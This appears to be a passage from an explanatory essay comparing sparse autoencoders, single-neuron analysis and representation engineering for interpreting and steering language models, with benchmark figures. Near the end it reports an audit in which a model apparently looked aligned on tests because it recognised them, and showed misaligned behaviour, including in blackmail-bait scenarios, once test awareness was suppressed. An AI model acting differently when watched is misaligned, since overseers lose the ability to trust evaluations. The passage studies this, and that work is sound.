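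These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on the usual measures. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, on how accurately a written description of a feature predicts when the feature will be active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a probe recognises a concept from a single feature. They scored slightly higher than normal SAEs, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing related facts.

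The restricted SAEs still had room to learn a good deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was unrelated to its starting value, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, scores for editing facts fell to around 0.6.

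Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. But the results still support the complaint about hype, because researchers had taken good scores on these measures as evidence that SAEs find a model's real features.

### Single neurons in 2026

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence. In 2019, Cammarata had helped find the original example of superposition, a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but now thinks it showed ordinary generalisation. Researchers at the time could make sense of almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer. With standard improvements to the architecture, and the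 same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in them.

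Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible result by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it would look unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) also found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, so researchers can trace circuits without training an SAE first.

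A model may still use a great many neurons at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or piece of a word as the smallest. The 2.9% figure is also an average, which can hide damage in rare cases, so it does not refute the argument about exceptions.

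In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) but not in the neurons. DeepMind's SAEs decomposed the residual stream, so DeepMind's conclusion and Linsefors's could both be right.

The neuron findings weaken the claim that a model's components can't be explained, but they provide less evidence about how the components combine. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. And if Cammarata is right, the field spent years building tools for a problem it had misdiagnosed, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's account of the field's record.

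### Practical returns

Potts disputes that the returns have been close to zero. In 2013, researchers used a new way of examining an image model to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a rival type of model. But these are performance gains, and Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability still had no safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or the fix. In the near term, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of behaviour, while treating interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

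That concession no longer holds for interpretability in the broad sense, because Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But those tools describe activations without reverse-engineering the model. Work on single neurons comes closer to a mechanistic success. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training, and that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Researchers had planted the behaviours, though, so this falls short of finding an unexpected danger in a commercial model.

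In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team turned to "pragmatic interpretability" and made practical results its main standard. One objection is that tests on today's models may favour methods that will stop working. A black-box method that performs better now may lose its advantage as models write out less of their reasoning. Basic research can also take a long time to become useful. Potts, writing before DeepMind's announcement, gave the example of number theory, which seemed to have no practical use until modern encryption. That example proves little by itself, because people remember the obscure fields that became useful and forget the rest. Cammarata's work is more relevant. It took many months of studying neurons and circuits, and its main result was a new account of how networks organise concepts. A team that judged each project by its performance on a safety task might not have funded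 it.

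## Representation engineering as the alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott would prioritize representation engineering (RepE) over mechanistic interpretability. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between individual neurons and another through patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. They thought the second school had better explained complex mental abilities, and that AI research had no equivalent to it.

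### How the method works

Suppose a researcher wants to find honesty in a model. The first step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in that trait and as little else as possible, such as the same statement with an instruction to be honest and then with an instruction to be dishonest. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations at a chosen layer. Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples. The simplest way to get a direction from these recordings is to subtract one average from the other:

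v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on honest prompts and h⁻ for those on dishonest prompts. To read the trait in a new activation vector h, the researcher computes h · v, a weighted sum like the one in a linear probe. To change the trait, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α weakens the trait.

Suppose a model has two neurons. The honest prompts give activations of (4, 6) and (6, 6), and the dishonest ones give (2, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference between them is v = (3, 4). The reading is the dot product of the activations with v, which averages 39 for honest prompts and 14 for dishonest ones. If a new answer has the activations (3, 1), its reading is 3 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 13, which suggests dishonesty. Adding v once gives (6, 5) and a reading of 38. Since adding v always raises the reading,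 an experiment is needed to check whether the answer becomes more honest.

Zou and colleagues mostly used a different formula, principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the paired differences vary most. When they compared several formulas on descriptions of better and worse situations, the difference of means did best overall. An ordinary linear probe was the most accurate at picking the better situation, but adding its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. A possible reason appears in the earlier toy model, where the probe for "cat" had the coefficients (1, 1, −1) but the cat pattern itself was (1, 1, 0). The −1 helps the probe ignore chairs and bread, but steering with the probe also lowers the activation of a neuron that has nothing to do with cats.

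### The claimed results

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott say, without giving figures, that RepE has made models more honest and more robust to attacks, made them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses, and edited their values. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap later examined appeared only to hide the knowledge, which is a reason for caution about such defences.

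The founding paper has early results on honesty and values. For honesty, Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose the true answer 35.9% of the time, and telling it to be truthful did not help. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised its score to 42.4%. The best method computed a new direction for each input by running the model with the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". It reached 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation.

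Zou and colleagues conclude that the model often represented the truth internally but did not output it. A black-box test supports this conclusion but also makes RepE look less necessary. When they asked the same model to rate in words how true each answer was, its ratings picked the right one 50.3% of the time. Reading a truthfulness direction from the activations scored between 49.6% and 54.2%, depending on the examples used to find it. RepE had a clearer advantage on the 7-billion-parameter model, where it scored at least 55.0% against 32.2% for the verbal ratings, and on the 70-billion-parameter model, where it scored at least 65.9% against 59.2%.

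In an experiment on values, the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model to imitate its own steered activations, then had it play 30 text-based games that score players for seeking power and behaving immorally. Its power score fell about 5%, from 105.4 to 99.9, and its immorality score fell about 4%, from 96.6 to 92.4. These reductions were small, and the model's reward in the games did not fall. The researchers' monitor for immorality, tested on another model, also reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they warn that it may not reliably track intent.

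### Removing whole layers

Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider a strong argument for RepE. They infer that studying individual components offers far less insight than studying how those components are organised. Zou and colleagues go further and call such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

Redundancy explains the findings at least as well. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so removing one layer deletes only that layer's contribution. A plane with two engines can fly on one, but engineers still explain its flight by describing the engines. "Much the same" also describes average behaviour, which leaves out the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

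One of Zou and colleagues' own results counts against the inference that a part explains little if the model still performs well without it. In their experiment on better and worse situations, one direction both predicted the model's judgements and steered its writing well, yet removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. By the same inference, this RepE direction would explain little too.

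Redundancy does make mechanistic work harder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists "self-repair" among the obstacles to reverse-engineering. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment understates what the first one normally does. This can make a real circuit difficult to demonstrate.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The team included Potts, who later defended interpretability against sceptics. Each test used 500 concepts from a public catalogue of SAE features, and another AI model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

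In the detection test, a method had to recognise text that contained the concept. The score means the same as in DeepMind's test of SAEs, with 1 for a perfect ranking. In the steering test, an AI judge gave each response separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any mark is zero.

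| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| The RepE paper's main formula | 0.712 | 0.127 |
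| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means beat SAEs on both tasks, but it steered badly too. Its average steering score was 0.239, and because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least three-quarters of its responses must have scored zero on at least one criterion. The RepE paper's main formula steered worse than SAEs did, but Wu and colleagues applied it to examples paired at random, and Zou and colleagues had found that it works better when the two examples in a pair differ only in the trait. The catalogue also leans towards concepts tied to particular words, whereas RepE is meant for broad traits such as honesty. ReFT-r1 is the most encouraging result for steering, because it also adds a single direction and scored more than twice as high as the difference of means.

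Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs can steer better than the test suggested. They blame the catalogue's labels, which AI models had written. To make better labels, they took posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept at most 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original test, scoring roughly 0.6. That is far above the score for the difference of means but below the score for prompting.

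This is a narrower success than the paper's subtitle, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen took the scores for LoRA and the difference of means from the original test instead of rerunning those methods on their own concepts. Their concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They reply that easier labels cannot explain everything, because SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept. But they kept only the best matches, so their result shows only that some SAE features steer well. A safety team that wants to change a particular trait needs a good feature for that trait, and would need labelled data to find it. With that data, the team could compute a difference of means directly.

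### The reliability of steering

Steering can improve the average score yet do nothing or backfire on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Steering helped on average but was unreliable for many behaviours. It worked better when the differences within the training pairs pointed the same way, as (2, 5) and (4, 3) roughly do in the example above, and when the two groups of activations were well separated. Braun suspects that steering fails when a model's representation of the behaviour is not close to a single direction.

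*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found a similar pattern across six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of how well steering works is the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. In the two-neuron example this is 25 / (1 + 1) = 12.5. If every activation lay three times as far from its group's average, the variance would be nine times as large and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. The study measured only how far steering shifted a model's preference between set answers, not whether the model's ordinary writing stayed fluent.

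Developers can use this ratio to decide when not to trust a direction. But Hendrycks and Hiscott want developers to set safety objectives and use a model's representations to make it comply with them. Steering would then have to work on unusual inputs as well as typical ones, so their objection about rare cases also applies to their own method.

### Whether the approaches are rivals

The two approaches share many methods, including steering with directions spread over many neurons. The linear probe that beat SAEs in DeepMind's experiment also resembles the reading step of RepE, since it learned a direction from contrasting examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite that result in support of the top-down approach. Marks would not count it as a success for any kind of interpretability, because a researcher who uses a probe only as a classifier does not examine or steer with the direction it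 learned. By that standard, RepE is interpretability when researchers steer with a direction or investigate what it represents, but not when they only use it to compute a score.

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known practical success for steering. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, and Nanda concluded that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for the task. The 8% is an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it does not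 recognise a test, because the subtraction can have side effects. Nanda's team considers ruling these out a core difficulty of such work.

The problem has persisted since that model. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had a modest effect on its behaviour.

The auditors also searched for features. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, and that such features were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Few researchers would have thought to write contrasting prompts about rationalism. Nanda similarly argues that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model,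 but work less well than steering vectors and probes when researchers already know which concept they want.

The main remaining difference between RepE and SAEs is that RepE needs someone to name the trait first. Zou and colleagues describe much of their procedure as unsupervised because it needs no labelled examples, but their prompts still name the trait they are looking for, such as honesty. An SAE may surface a trait that nobody thought to look for, though someone must then notice it among millions of features.

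Marks thinks interpretability matters even more for traits that people can name but cannot isolate with data. For example, one model might report what it believes, while another reports what it expects the human to believe. If both give the same answers to every question that people can check, no set of labelled answers will distinguish them. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put enough effort into creating the data.

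Hendrycks and Hiscott also use Amodei's "MRI for AI" analogy to argue against his position. They point out that an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are associated with a task but cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron, so the analogy may favour top-down methods. They are right about scanners, but a scan can also reveal a tumour the doctor did not suspect, whereas a RepE reading covers only the trait someone chose to measure.
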